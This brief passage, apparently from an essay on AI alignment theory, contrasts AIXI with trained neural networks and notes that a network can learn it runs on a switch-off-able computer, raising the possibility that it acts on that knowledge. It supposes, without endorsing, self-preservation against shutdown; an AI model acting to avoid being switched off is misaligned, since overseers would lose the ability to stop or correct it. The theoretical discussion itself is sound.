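Unlike AIXI, a trained network is not designed as if its program lay outside the world, so it can learn from data, like any other fact, that it runs on a computer that people can switch off. Whether it acts on this depends on what its training has led it to pursue.
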